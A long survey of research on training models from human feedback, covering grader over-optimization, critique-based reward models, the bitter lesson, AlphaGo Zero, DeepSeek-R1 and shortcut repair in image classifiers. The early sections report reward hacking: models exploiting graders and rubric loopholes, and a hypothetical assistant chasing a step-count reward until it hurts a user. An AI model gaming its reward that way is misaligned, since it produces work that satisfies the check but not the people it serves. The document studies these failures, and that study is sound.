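Ye and Benton offer a simple approximation of why training against a grader can improve stories at first and later make them worse. They multiply each answer's advantage under the grader, meaning its score minus the average, by its advantage under the expert. If the average of these products is positive, training against the grader should improve the expert's score. Suppose the grader scores one story 2 points above average and another 2 below, and the expert scores them 10 above and 10 below. Both products are 20, so training helps. Later, after the model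 has stopped making the mistakes that both judges dislike, the grader may still score one story 2 above average and another 2 below because the first is more ornate, while the expert scores them 10 below and 10 above. Both products are then −20, so training makes the stories worse.

In the experiments, agreement between grader and expert did decline as training went on. But the approximation was too optimistic, often predicting improvement while the expert's scores were falling. One possible reason is that some failures are sudden. In one run, for example, the stories became extremely long and switched between languages.

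Over-optimization was hard to reverse, so Ye and Benton tried to catch it early:

1. Train the model against the grader, checking a small sample of its answers with the expert every 50 steps.
2. Stop when the expert's scores fall.
3. Collect critiques of the model's latest answers, use them to update the grader, and continue training.

They first updated the grader by changing its prompt. The expert model compared its judgments with the grader's on ten answers, then wrote a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring them. They used most of the expert samples to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimization. The first update helped on stories, but later ones added little. After several hundred steps, the grader gave nearly everything high marks, and a new rubric did not restore its ability to tell good stories from bad ones.

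They also fine-tuned the grader's weights on the expert's critiques and scores. These graders were more robust, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

| Grader | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Not updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
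| Fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

For Haiku 4.5, rewriting the prompt was no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Fine-tuning worked well for both models, but only with enough data. With only a few critiques, it lowered the story grader's agreement with the expert.

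The written part of the feedback was essential. Ye and Benton trained another story grader on the expert's scores alone, using as many samples as the largest fine-tuning run, and the model over-optimized against it within 200 steps after every update. A grader trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores. A critique identifies the qualities that earned the score, while a grader trained only on scores has to infer them and can learn something that merely correlates with good stories.

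Fresh critiques also mattered. When the researchers restarted story training from the beginning, graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader did not. It had learned only from stories written before training, which lacked the faults that training later produced. For the prompt-based graders, sending the expert random answers worked as well as sending those on which grader and expert disagreed most.

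The results come from two tasks and only one or two runs per method. The expert model also judged the final answers, so the experiment measures how well a model learned to satisfy that particular judge, whose judgments may be more consistent than a person's. Despite the savings, the method would still take a lot of time with real people. Even the smallest fine-tuning runs began with 3,000 critiques, which would take a person 500 hours at ten minutes each.

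### Rubrics and reasons

A model can over-optimize for a rubric. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes rubrics with loopholes from rubrics that omit a fault the model has only recently developed. For example, a rubric for research plans might award points for naming a control group, and a model could then name one in every plan, whether or not it makes sense. *CARE* recommends updating the rubric during training, as Ye and Benton did. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training, and also describes leaving out some criteria at random at each step so that the rubric varies during training.

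Graders can also be right for the wrong reasons, like the image classifiers that relied on a watermark. Many graders write a critique of two answers and then choose the better one, but their training rewards only the choice. A guess is right half the time, so training often reinforces a bad critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared graders' critiques with critiques that people had written of the same answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique missed or contradicted the person's main points 26 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these critiques may still have been sound.

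Wang and colleagues then gave graders an extra reward when a correct choice came with a critique that matched the human one. Accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. A language model trained with the improved grader won 52 per cent of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary grader, and lost 39 per cent.

Most training data have no human critiques, and applying the extra reward only to the examples that had them worked worse than not using it at all. The researchers therefore trained a second model to predict the reward for the remaining examples. This model had to keep learning alongside the grader, because its accuracy declined as the grader's critiques changed.

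Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the critique's content. From 12,000 examples with human critiques, a model learns to list the points that a good critique should cover. It then produces such lists for 48,000 examples that have only a preferred answer. If a grader's critique covers *m* points correctly, omits *u* and gets *e* wrong, it earns

$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

With three points correct, one missing and one wrong, the score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. Omitting the wrong point raises the score to 0.75, so a grader scores higher by leaving out a point than by getting it wrong. When all of a grader's choices are wrong, the list also shows what the grader missed, without revealing the right choice. This method beat Wang and colleagues' method on all seven benchmarks in the comparison.

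### Mistaken critiques and human critics

Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow even wrong critiques, but they do not measure this risk. None of Song, Huang, or Ye and Benton tested training with deliberately wrong critiques.

The methods should differ in how well they cope with wrong feedback. If a critic objects to a correct step in a maths solution, the revision will probably fail the answer check. GOLF then won't use the revision as an example, and Song and colleagues' first method will make the model less likely to produce it. Open-ended writing has less protection, because there GOLF's critic also provided the score and could reward a revision for following the critic's bad advice. A grader fine-tuned on an expert's critiques has no independent check, so it learns the expert's mistakes too.

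The same problem affects learning from ordinary users. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on 14,000 real conversations in which people had replied to a chatbot's answers. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method shows the model this complaint and recalculates the probability of each word in the original answer. The advantage of a word is

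$$A = \log \frac{p(\text{word, with the complaint})}{p(\text{word, without it})}$$

If the complaint lowers a word's probability from 0.6 to 0.1, the word's advantage is about −1.8, and training makes it less likely. A "yes" whose probability stays the same gets an advantage of 0. The complaint therefore affects only the words it bears on, but if the user is wrong and the model believes the complaint, training reinforces the error. Training on the conversations still raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on a standard chat test from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent and Qwen3-4B's from 37.9 to 46.1, although the smaller model got slightly worse at maths and programming.

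The largest of these tests in which people were asked for critiques involved 411 finance professionals. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) had them compare three AI-written company briefings at a time, vote for the best and explain what would improve it. The professionals wrote 3,853 critiques. A language model then revised the winning briefings once using the critiques and once using only the votes, from which it had to infer the reasons. The revision changed no model's weights, so the test concerns the information in the critiques and not how well a model learns from them.

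Another 100 professionals, who didn't know which version was which, preferred both kinds of revision to the originals and rated the two about equally overall. The written critiques led to improvements that drew more on financial knowledge, while the votes alone were better for finding and removing irrelevant material.

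## When human knowledge slows or caps a learner

The experiments described so far mostly measured the effect of human input over a single training run of minutes, hours or days. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked at 70 years of AI research and concluded that building in human knowledge helps at first but hurts later.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases his argument on four claims about the history of the field:

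1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses more and more computing power for search and learning.

Chess researchers designed programs around human understanding of the game, and speech researchers used their knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. But adding human knowledge does not always speed up learning. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, candidate limits slowed learning in two of four tasks unless the method also eliminated the bad candidates.

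To support the fourth claim, Sutton points out that a program relying on massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, and that statistical methods won out in speech recognition. He attributes these results to computing getting steadily cheaper. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, cheaper computers alone will match a fivefold learning speedup from advice in about 4.6 years.

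That doesn't show that advice does harm, since a researcher could use both the advice and the cheaper computers. Sutton agrees that the two are compatible in principle, but says they compete in practice. Time spent on one is not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates methods in ways that make them harder to scale up. These are reasons why a research field might stall, but they don't imply that a particular agent will end up worse for having had advice.

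In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that if an expert judges an agent's actions without seeing their consequences, the agent can't discover a strategy that is better than the expert realises, because the expert will give it a low score. They prefer rewards measured in the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor. They cite AlphaProof, which writes formal mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 proofs by people, then generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

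### Go without human games

The best-known evidence comes from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. This version, AlphaGo Lee, first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and started from random play.

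Its neural network takes in the board position and produces a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of who will win. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs a search of 1,600 simulations, which favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions or that it has rarely tried.
2. It records the share of the search π that went to each move, and the result *z* of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
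3. It adjusts the network to reduce the following error, plus a small penalty for large weights:

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1, but the look-ahead search uses 60 per cent of its simulations on that move. Training then raises the probability towards 0.6, and the next search starts from a better network. The search therefore replaces human experts as the source of training examples, and its examples improve as the network does.

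AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100 games to 0 at the end of the three days. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months and used 12 times as many chips in the match.

But the programs' networks also had different designs. In a separate test, the newer design added about 1,200 points on the Elo scale, which rates playing strength. A player 1,200 points ahead loses about one game in a thousand, so the new design could explain the 100–0 result by itself.

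AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and used some hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat it by 89 games to 11. The match result doesn't show the effect of the human games separately from that of the hand-designed features. AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0, so any cap the human games put on its performance was far above the level of the people who played them.

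Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design only on human games and compared it with the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, using games between professionals.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves and played better at first, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours. A network can predict moves better but play worse because the most popular move is not always the best one. For example, if 60 per cent of players choose a move that wins 45 per cent of the time and the rest choose one that wins 55 per cent, the best prediction is the weaker move. The human games came from amateurs, and the network trained on them had no practice afterwards,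 so this result shows the limits of copying alone.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and eventually favored some previously unknown ones. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn. Giving it knowledge of ladders might well have saved some training.

### Exact rules and cheap practice

AlphaGo Zero's designers still gave it some human knowledge, including the rules, the list of legal moves, the scoring method and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. With the rules, the program could simulate any move exactly and determine the winner of every game. A physical robot usually can't do either. If each attempt took 10 seconds, 4.9 million attempts would take a year and a half nonstop. HIL-SERL's robots learned in hours, but without human demonstrations or takeovers they failed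 on all three tasks tested.

Practice may not be enough, even in a simulated game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, an agent for a war game with about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. If the agent has learned to fight with ground units, it can discover that aircraft are better only by following a precise sequence of steps to build them and then learning to use them well. Until then, every attempt makes its results worse, so it is very unlikely to discover the advantage of aircraft through random exploration.

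AlphaStar therefore used human games in three ways. It started by copying how the humans played. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty when its action probabilities differed from those of the policy it had learned by copying, and in some games it also received a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. The researchers tested these uses in a simplified setting with one map and limited training.

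| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Copying only | 936 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and strategy rewards | 1,540 |

The agent without human games was weaker than the game's easiest built-in opponent, which was rated 418. It might have improved with more training. But reinforcement learning after copying added 464 points with the penalty and only 84 without it, so human knowledge was still useful long after the start of training. It also didn't hold the agent at the level of the people it copied. In the full game, copying alone produced an agent better than 84 per cent of ranked players, and the final agent was better than 99.8 per cent.

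### A language model without worked solutions

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) argues that the comparison between games and language fails because human knowledge is a large part of what a language model has to learn. A program can generate new Go games indefinitely, but it can't generate the facts needed for a news summary. Rogers quotes Sutton's 2025 remark that language models are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

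In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek tested whether a model could learn to reason without copying people's solutions. They suspected that human solutions would limit exploration, partly because people often leave out the steps where they check their work, so they skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples. Their model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, earned rewards only for correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

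But the starting model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, mostly from web pages and e-books. They included a lot of mathematics and code, which the researchers say let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The training method, GRPO, needs at least one correct answer in each group of answers, and here each group had 16. If all questions are equally hard, a model with a success rate of 15.6 per cent produces a correct answer in 93 per cent of groups, while a model that wrote random text would almost never produce one.

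R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers began with a few thousand curated examples. They took correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero, and people rewrote some of them in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. The table shows R1-Zero and three stages of R1.

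| | R1-Zero | R1 after curated examples | R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Programming contest rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |

The curated examples seem to have made R1 much better at following instructions but worse at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower mathematics scores to the small number of examples. But R1-Zero had already completed 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, and R1 had not yet started any. R1's score of 59.0 per cent on AIME at that point was a large gain over the starting model's 15.6 per cent. The final R1 still did worse than R1-Zero on the olympiad problems, but it had also trained on many other kinds of data, so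 the curated examples may not be responsible.

### Knowing how and knowing what

The curated examples taught the model something that its original reward didn't measure. R1-Zero earned the same reward for a correct answer whether or not its reasoning mixed two languages, so further training didn't discourage the mixing. For R1, the researchers added a reward for using one language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but people preferred the result.

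An agent may eventually discover for itself how to do a task, such as which openings are good in Go, but knowledge of what the task is has to come from outside. Practice makes an agent better at earning whatever reward it receives, so more practice would only have made the bicycle agent better at riding in circles. The rules of Go already define exactly what counts as winning, so AlphaGo Zero's success is evidence that experience can replace knowledge of how to do a task, but not that it can replace knowledge of what the task is.

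DeepSeek's researchers ran into this limit. They left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it was hard to tell whether a proof was correct. For general helpfulness, they used a learned proxy reward, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because the model could learn to exploit it.

Silver and Sutton propose that users guide the reward. A user might ask an assistant to "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The user's reported satisfaction would then adjust the network, so a little human input could direct a lot of practice. Silver and Sutton don't object to human feedback about consequences, such as how a cake tasted to someone who ate it. But an expert who judges the recipe in advance may reject a good one.

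This proposal works only if users notice a mistaken reward before it does serious harm. If the reward depends heavily on step count, an assistant may spend weeks urging a user with a bad knee to walk more before the pain becomes obvious. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their approach doesn't guarantee the agent's goals will match the user's.

### Letting human influence fade

If knowledge of how to do a task helps an agent early but limits it later, a designer can withdraw that knowledge gradually. The simplest way is to reduce the weight of the advice on a schedule, as Torrey and colleagues did in simulated soccer. This assumes that the designer can predict when the agent will know better than the adviser, and that the agent will by then have encountered the situations the advice covers. Potential-based shaping needs no schedule because it doesn't change which policy is best, but a constraint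 that rules out the best policy limits the agent's performance until the designer removes it.

A designer can also shrink an imitation term, such as AlphaStar's penalty for departing from the copied policy. In a common version, the agent maximises its expected reward minus λ times a measure of the difference between the two policies, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single decision, the best policy is then

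$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{human}}(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose action A 90 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent of the time, but A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.7. With λ at 1, the agent chooses B only 12 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.1, it chooses B 45 per cent of the time, and with λ at 0.02, it almost always chooses B. If people never choose B, the agent won't choose it either until λ reaches zero.

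DeepSeek's researchers penalised R1-Zero for departing from a reference model, but replaced the reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. The penalty therefore discouraged sudden changes but let the model move far from its starting point over time. Weakening an imitation term in either way assumes the reward is trustworthy, since staying close to human behaviour also keeps an agent from exploiting a mistaken reward.

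Methods such as HIL-SERL need no schedule because they treat human recordings as experience to learn from rather than answers to copy. This approach requires a reward that distinguishes good recordings from bad ones, and enough exploration to find better behavior than the recordings contain.

### Counting the person's hours

Human help that fades can still cost more than it saves. In an invented example, an agent needs 12,000 attempts to learn a task alone, but only 3,000 if a person watches and corrects it. The person costs $40 an hour. In a simulator, each attempt takes 3 seconds and computing costs $2 an hour. On a physical robot, each attempt takes 30 seconds and the equipment costs $50 an hour. If the person watches every attempt, the help raises the total cost from $20 to $105 in the simulator but lowers it from $5,000 to $2,250 on the robot.

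| | Alone | With a person watching |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 10 hours, $20 | 2.5 hours, $105 |
| Physical robot | 100 hours, $5,000 | 25 hours, $2,250 |

The person saves three quarters of the attempts in both cases, but makes training five times as expensive in the simulator and less than half as expensive on the robot. If the machine costs *c* an hour and the person costs *w*, help is worthwhile only if

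$$\frac{\text{attempts with help}}{\text{attempts alone}} < \frac{c}{c+w}$$

In the simulator, this fraction is 2/42, so the person would have to eliminate more than 95 per cent of the attempts. On the robot, it is 50/90, so eliminating 45 per cent would be enough.

Human input can cost less per run if the designer reuses it. Suppose a person spends half an hour recording demonstrations, at a cost of $20, and these save as many attempts as live corrections would. A single run in the simulator then costs $25, still more than the $20 it costs without help. But researchers often train an agent many times while adjusting its settings. Using the same recordings for ten runs lowers the average cost to $7 per run, whereas a person giving live corrections would have to watch all ten.

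## Correcting the reasons behind a model's predictions

Cheaper computing can replace human input that only saves practice. It can't replace the knowledge that a feature is irrelevant when every training example suggests that it matters. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a dataset with this flaw. (This is a different Ross from the one who co-wrote the DAgger paper.)

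One experiment added a grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the patch for the digit *y* had a shade of 255 − 25*y*, so every 3 had a shade of 180 and every 7 a shade of 80. In the test images, the shade was random. A small neural network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right but only 55 per cent of the test images. The same kind of network scored 96 per cent on digits without patches. For one 7 that the network had labelled as a 3, the explanation of its prediction highlighted the patch.

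### Penalizing the wrong reasons

Anyone who sees these images can say that the patch is irrelevant. Ross and colleagues turn that judgment into a penalty. They measure how much the network relies on a pixel by its *input gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Apart from a small penalty for large weights, training minimizes

$$-\sum_n \log \hat y_{n,\text{correct}} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

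Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to class *k* for image *n*, and $x_{nd}$ is pixel *d* of that image. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The second grows when small changes to the marked pixels would change the prediction.

Suppose a model has to tell 3s from 7s and has two inputs, one for the shape and one for the patch. Each input is 1 for a 7 and −1 for a 3. The model multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up to get *z*, and gives "7" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With a weight of 3 on the patch and 0 on the shape, it gives the correct digit a probability of 0.95 on every training image. Swapping the weights gives the same probabilities, so both models have the same prediction error. But the model that uses the patch has a penalty of about 7.4 per image, before multiplying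 by λ, and the one that uses the shape has none. A model that splits the weight evenly has a penalty of 1.8, so training keeps moving weight from the patch to the shape.

The method penalizes reliance on irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding reliance on relevant ones because nobody knows how large a relevant pixel's gradient should be. For example, when the network's confidence is high, a small change to one stroke should hardly affect its prediction. Ross and colleagues also chose to penalize reliance on the marked pixels rather than delete them because people's markings may be imprecise.

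Picking the λ that gives the best accuracy on held-out examples, as designers usually do, would favour the shortcut because those examples contain the same patches. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms are about the same size. If λ is much larger, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

When the patch was marked in every training image, test accuracy matched that of a network trained and tested on clean digits. The researchers placed the patches and generated the markings automatically, so this experiment involved no human teacher.

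Markings can also save training data. In a second dataset of tiny coloured images, two rules fitted the labels equally well. One class had four corners of the same colour and three different colours in the middle of the top row, and the other class had neither. Networks always learned the corner rule unless the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant. Marking about 1,000 images, 5 per cent of the dataset, was enough to make networks learn the top-row rule instead, and 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.

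When the researchers instead marked everything except the corners, the network reached 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without markings. However, this marking nearly reveals the rule. Marking only the corners lowered accuracy when there were few images, perhaps because the remaining rule was harder to learn.

### Correcting explanations one case at a time

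To mark a patch in advance, someone has to know about it. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a procedure in which a person can discover the shortcut during training. They call it *explanatory interactive learning*, and their version of it is CAIPI:

1. The program selects an example without a label, usually one the model is unsure about.
2. It shows a person the model's prediction and an explanation, such as the words or image regions that influenced the prediction most.
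3. If the prediction is wrong, the person corrects it. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have mattered.
4. The program converts the markings into new training examples, retrains the model and returns to the first step.

The explanations come from LIME, a method that works with any classifier. It repeatedly alters parts of the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

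The new training examples are *counterexamples*, copies of the original with the marked part changed but the label kept. If a person marks the patch on a picture of a shirt, the program adds copies with patches of other shades, all labelled "shirt", so that the patch no longer predicts the label. Unlike a gradient penalty, this also works for models without gradients.

Teso and Kersting tested counterexamples on pictures of clothing with the same kind of patches. Test accuracy was 48 per cent without corrections, 82 per cent with one counterexample for every training image and 86 per cent with five. Training with Ross and colleagues' penalty instead gave 85 per cent. A simulated annotator marked every patch perfectly in tens of thousands of images, which no person would do.

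Corrections also work only if the model can express the intended rule. On the coloured images, a linear classifier that spreads its weight over many features hardly changed in response to the simulated annotator's corrections. A similar classifier that concentrates its weight on a few features moved clearly towards whichever rule the annotator taught.

### Diseased sugar beets

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) found a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added to the data. They trained a network to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus, using hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than the three in an ordinary photograph. The network was 99 per cent accurate, which seemed too good because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

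Explanations showed that the network identified infected samples mostly by the agar, the nutrient gel under the pieces of leaf, rather than by the spots. The agar reflected light differently in the two groups. A plant physiologist studied the explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers simulated image-by-image interaction with the expert by applying this one decision to every image as a mask, then retrained the network with a penalty like Ross and colleagues'.

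They had no images without the shortcut, so they made some by replacing the background in the test images with an average colour.

| Background in the test images | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

Someone who looked only at the first row would have rejected the repair. But with one of the two replacement backgrounds, the original network did no better than chance, while the repaired one was still right 82 per cent of the time.

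The correction worked less well on a second network, which was trained on ordinary colour images. Its accuracy fell from 89 to 87 per cent, and it still used the background to some extent at every setting of the penalty. The hyperspectral network had relied mainly on wavelengths that ordinary colour images don't contain, and penalising the use of the background can't supply that missing information.

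### Repaired explanations and repaired models

Repairing a model through its explanations may change the explanations more than the model. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six repair methods using simulated feedback. After each repair, it measured how strongly the patch was highlighted in three kinds of explanation: input gradients, LIME, and Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the later layers of an image network. The table shows the results for four of the methods on the clothing pictures, where a network trained without patches scored 89.1 per cent.

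| Repair method | Test accuracy | Patch in input gradients | Patch in Grad-CAM | Patch in LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 25.0% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 89.4% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 78.6% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 38.1% |
| Counterexamples | 87.7% | 8.1% | 24.4% | 31.1% |
| Reward for using the right region | 58.2% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Input gradients and Grad-CAM each highlighted the patch least when the penalty had been applied to that same method. After the penalty on input gradients, the patch vanished from them but stayed prominent in the other two explanations. Accuracy had fully recovered, so those two explanations may have exaggerated how much the network still used the patch. Explanations can also miss a shortcut. In one of the digit examples, Grad-CAM did not highlight the patch even though the unrepaired network clearly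 depended on it. Checking a repair with the same kind of explanation used to make it will therefore give an overly optimistic result, and a test on images without the shortcut is more reliable.

On photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain coloured patches, none of the six methods raised accuracy above the original 88.4 per cent. The penalty on Grad-CAM nevertheless cut the patches' Grad-CAM score from 35.2 to 0.9 per cent. The patches were already in the photographs, so the researchers had no matching clean version of the data to show how much accuracy could be recovered. After one repair, the explanations also highlighted dark corners in the photographs, which may be another shortcut.

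Friedrich and colleagues also varied the quality of the simulated feedback. On the digits, the penalty on input gradients raised accuracy by 19.9 points with correct masks, 19.6 with masks that covered only part of the patch, and 3.3 with meaningless masks. Counterexamples raised it by 20 points with correct masks but only 6.7 with partial ones, because the altered copies still contained some of the original patch. Another method, CDEP, raised it by 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 with meaningless ones, so almost none of its gain on this task came from the teacher's knowledge.

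The penalty on input gradients needed only a few dozen marked images to overcome the patch, while counterexamples needed many more. Most of the methods also worked on a network that had already learned the shortcut, which is useful because people usually discover bugs after training.

### Showing the model the right region

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) argue that penalizing wrong reasons doesn't teach a model the right ones. A network penalized for using the corner patch can still use any other feature that happens to fit the labels. They also object to relying on explanations during training, citing tests by Adebayo and colleagues in which many popular kinds of explanation failed basic checks. Finally, they argue that the prediction error and the penalty can work against each other. If the error pushes a weight up by 0.3 and the penalty pushes it down by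 0.3, the weight doesn't move.

In their method, a person marks a small region that is enough to justify the label, such as the beak that distinguishes two nearly identical species of bird. The network gets an extra layer between the part that extracts features from the image and the part that chooses a label. Training alternates between two stages:

1. An ordinary update changes the whole network to reduce its prediction error.
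2. The program blacks out everything except the marked region and records the features that the network extracts. It then adjusts only the extra layer, so that the features of the full image come out similar to those of the marked region.

So the extra layer learns to filter out features from the rest of the image. To test the method, Tao and Shokri marked the training images with coloured or white squares that gave away the label, then measured accuracy on images without squares. Each task had two classes, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

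| Task | Training images | Labels only | Penalty on input gradients | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings of foxes and cats | 1,000 | 60.1% | 60.5% | 72.8% |
| Triangles pointing up or down | 100 | 60.6% | 57.5% | 78.4% |
| Two species of bird | 60 | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.8% |

The method clearly helped, but it didn't always remove the shortcut. It scored 90.3 per cent on foxes and cats without the squares, so the squares still lowered its score there by more than 17 points, but they didn't lower its score on the birds.

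The penalty's poor results are harder to interpret. Tao and Shokri cite Friedrich and colleagues as evidence that such penalties often don't beat ordinary training. Friedrich and colleagues' tables support this for the skin photographs, but nearly every method brought a large improvement on the digits and clothing. Tao and Shokri used far fewer images, and the marked regions in their tasks were tiny. Their results are evidence that penalties can fail under those conditions, but they aren't evidence that penalties generally fail.

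Tao and Shokri also argue that explanations are cheaper than more data. They put the price at 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for marking a region, so an image with both costs 4.8 cents, four times as much as one with only a label. On foxes and cats without planted squares, 50 images with explanations were as good as 500 with labels alone, which cuts the cost from $6.00 to $2.40. But 500 images with explanations were only about as good as 1,500 with labels alone, so the explanations raised the cost from $18 to $24. At these prices, explanations save money only when they reduce the number of images needed more than fourfold. If every image contains the shortcut, however, buying more images doesn't help.

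### Generating pictures that expose the shortcut

Some shortcuts can't be marked as a region of an image. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) describes a classifier for microscope images of rat ovaries that had to use follicles' layers of cells to tell "primordial" follicles from "growing" ones. Growing follicles are also usually bigger, and highlighting a follicle doesn't reveal whether the classifier is using its size or its cells.

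Of the 1,507 images, 776 showed small primordial follicles and 459 showed big growing ones. A classifier that used only size would get these 1,235 images right and the other 272 wrong, for an accuracy of 82 per cent. Bender and colleagues instead averaged the accuracies for the four combinations of size and type, so this classifier would score 50 per cent.

One method uses an image generator to change a picture just enough to make the classifier change its answer. A teacher then compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed. For example, a classifier trained on few blond men may treat being a woman as evidence of blond hair. When the generator tries to turn a blond woman into someone the classifier calls "not blond", it may produce a blond man. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so the program adds the picture to the training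 data with the label "blond" and retrains the classifier. The teacher doesn't have to mark a region of the picture or know about the shortcut beforehand.

The next table gives the average accuracy across the four groups, including that of the best of five competing methods for each task.

| Task | Shortcut | No repair | Best competing method | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
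| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells | Hospital equipment | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle type | Follicle size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Most of the competing methods had an advantage because the researchers gave them information about which training images contained the shortcut. But the simulated teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on data without the shortcut, and anyone who had such data could simply train the classifier on them. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the squares, where the person's judgments also improved the classifier, though somewhat less than the simulated teacher's. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance, so the improvement came from the judgments and not merely from the extra pictures.

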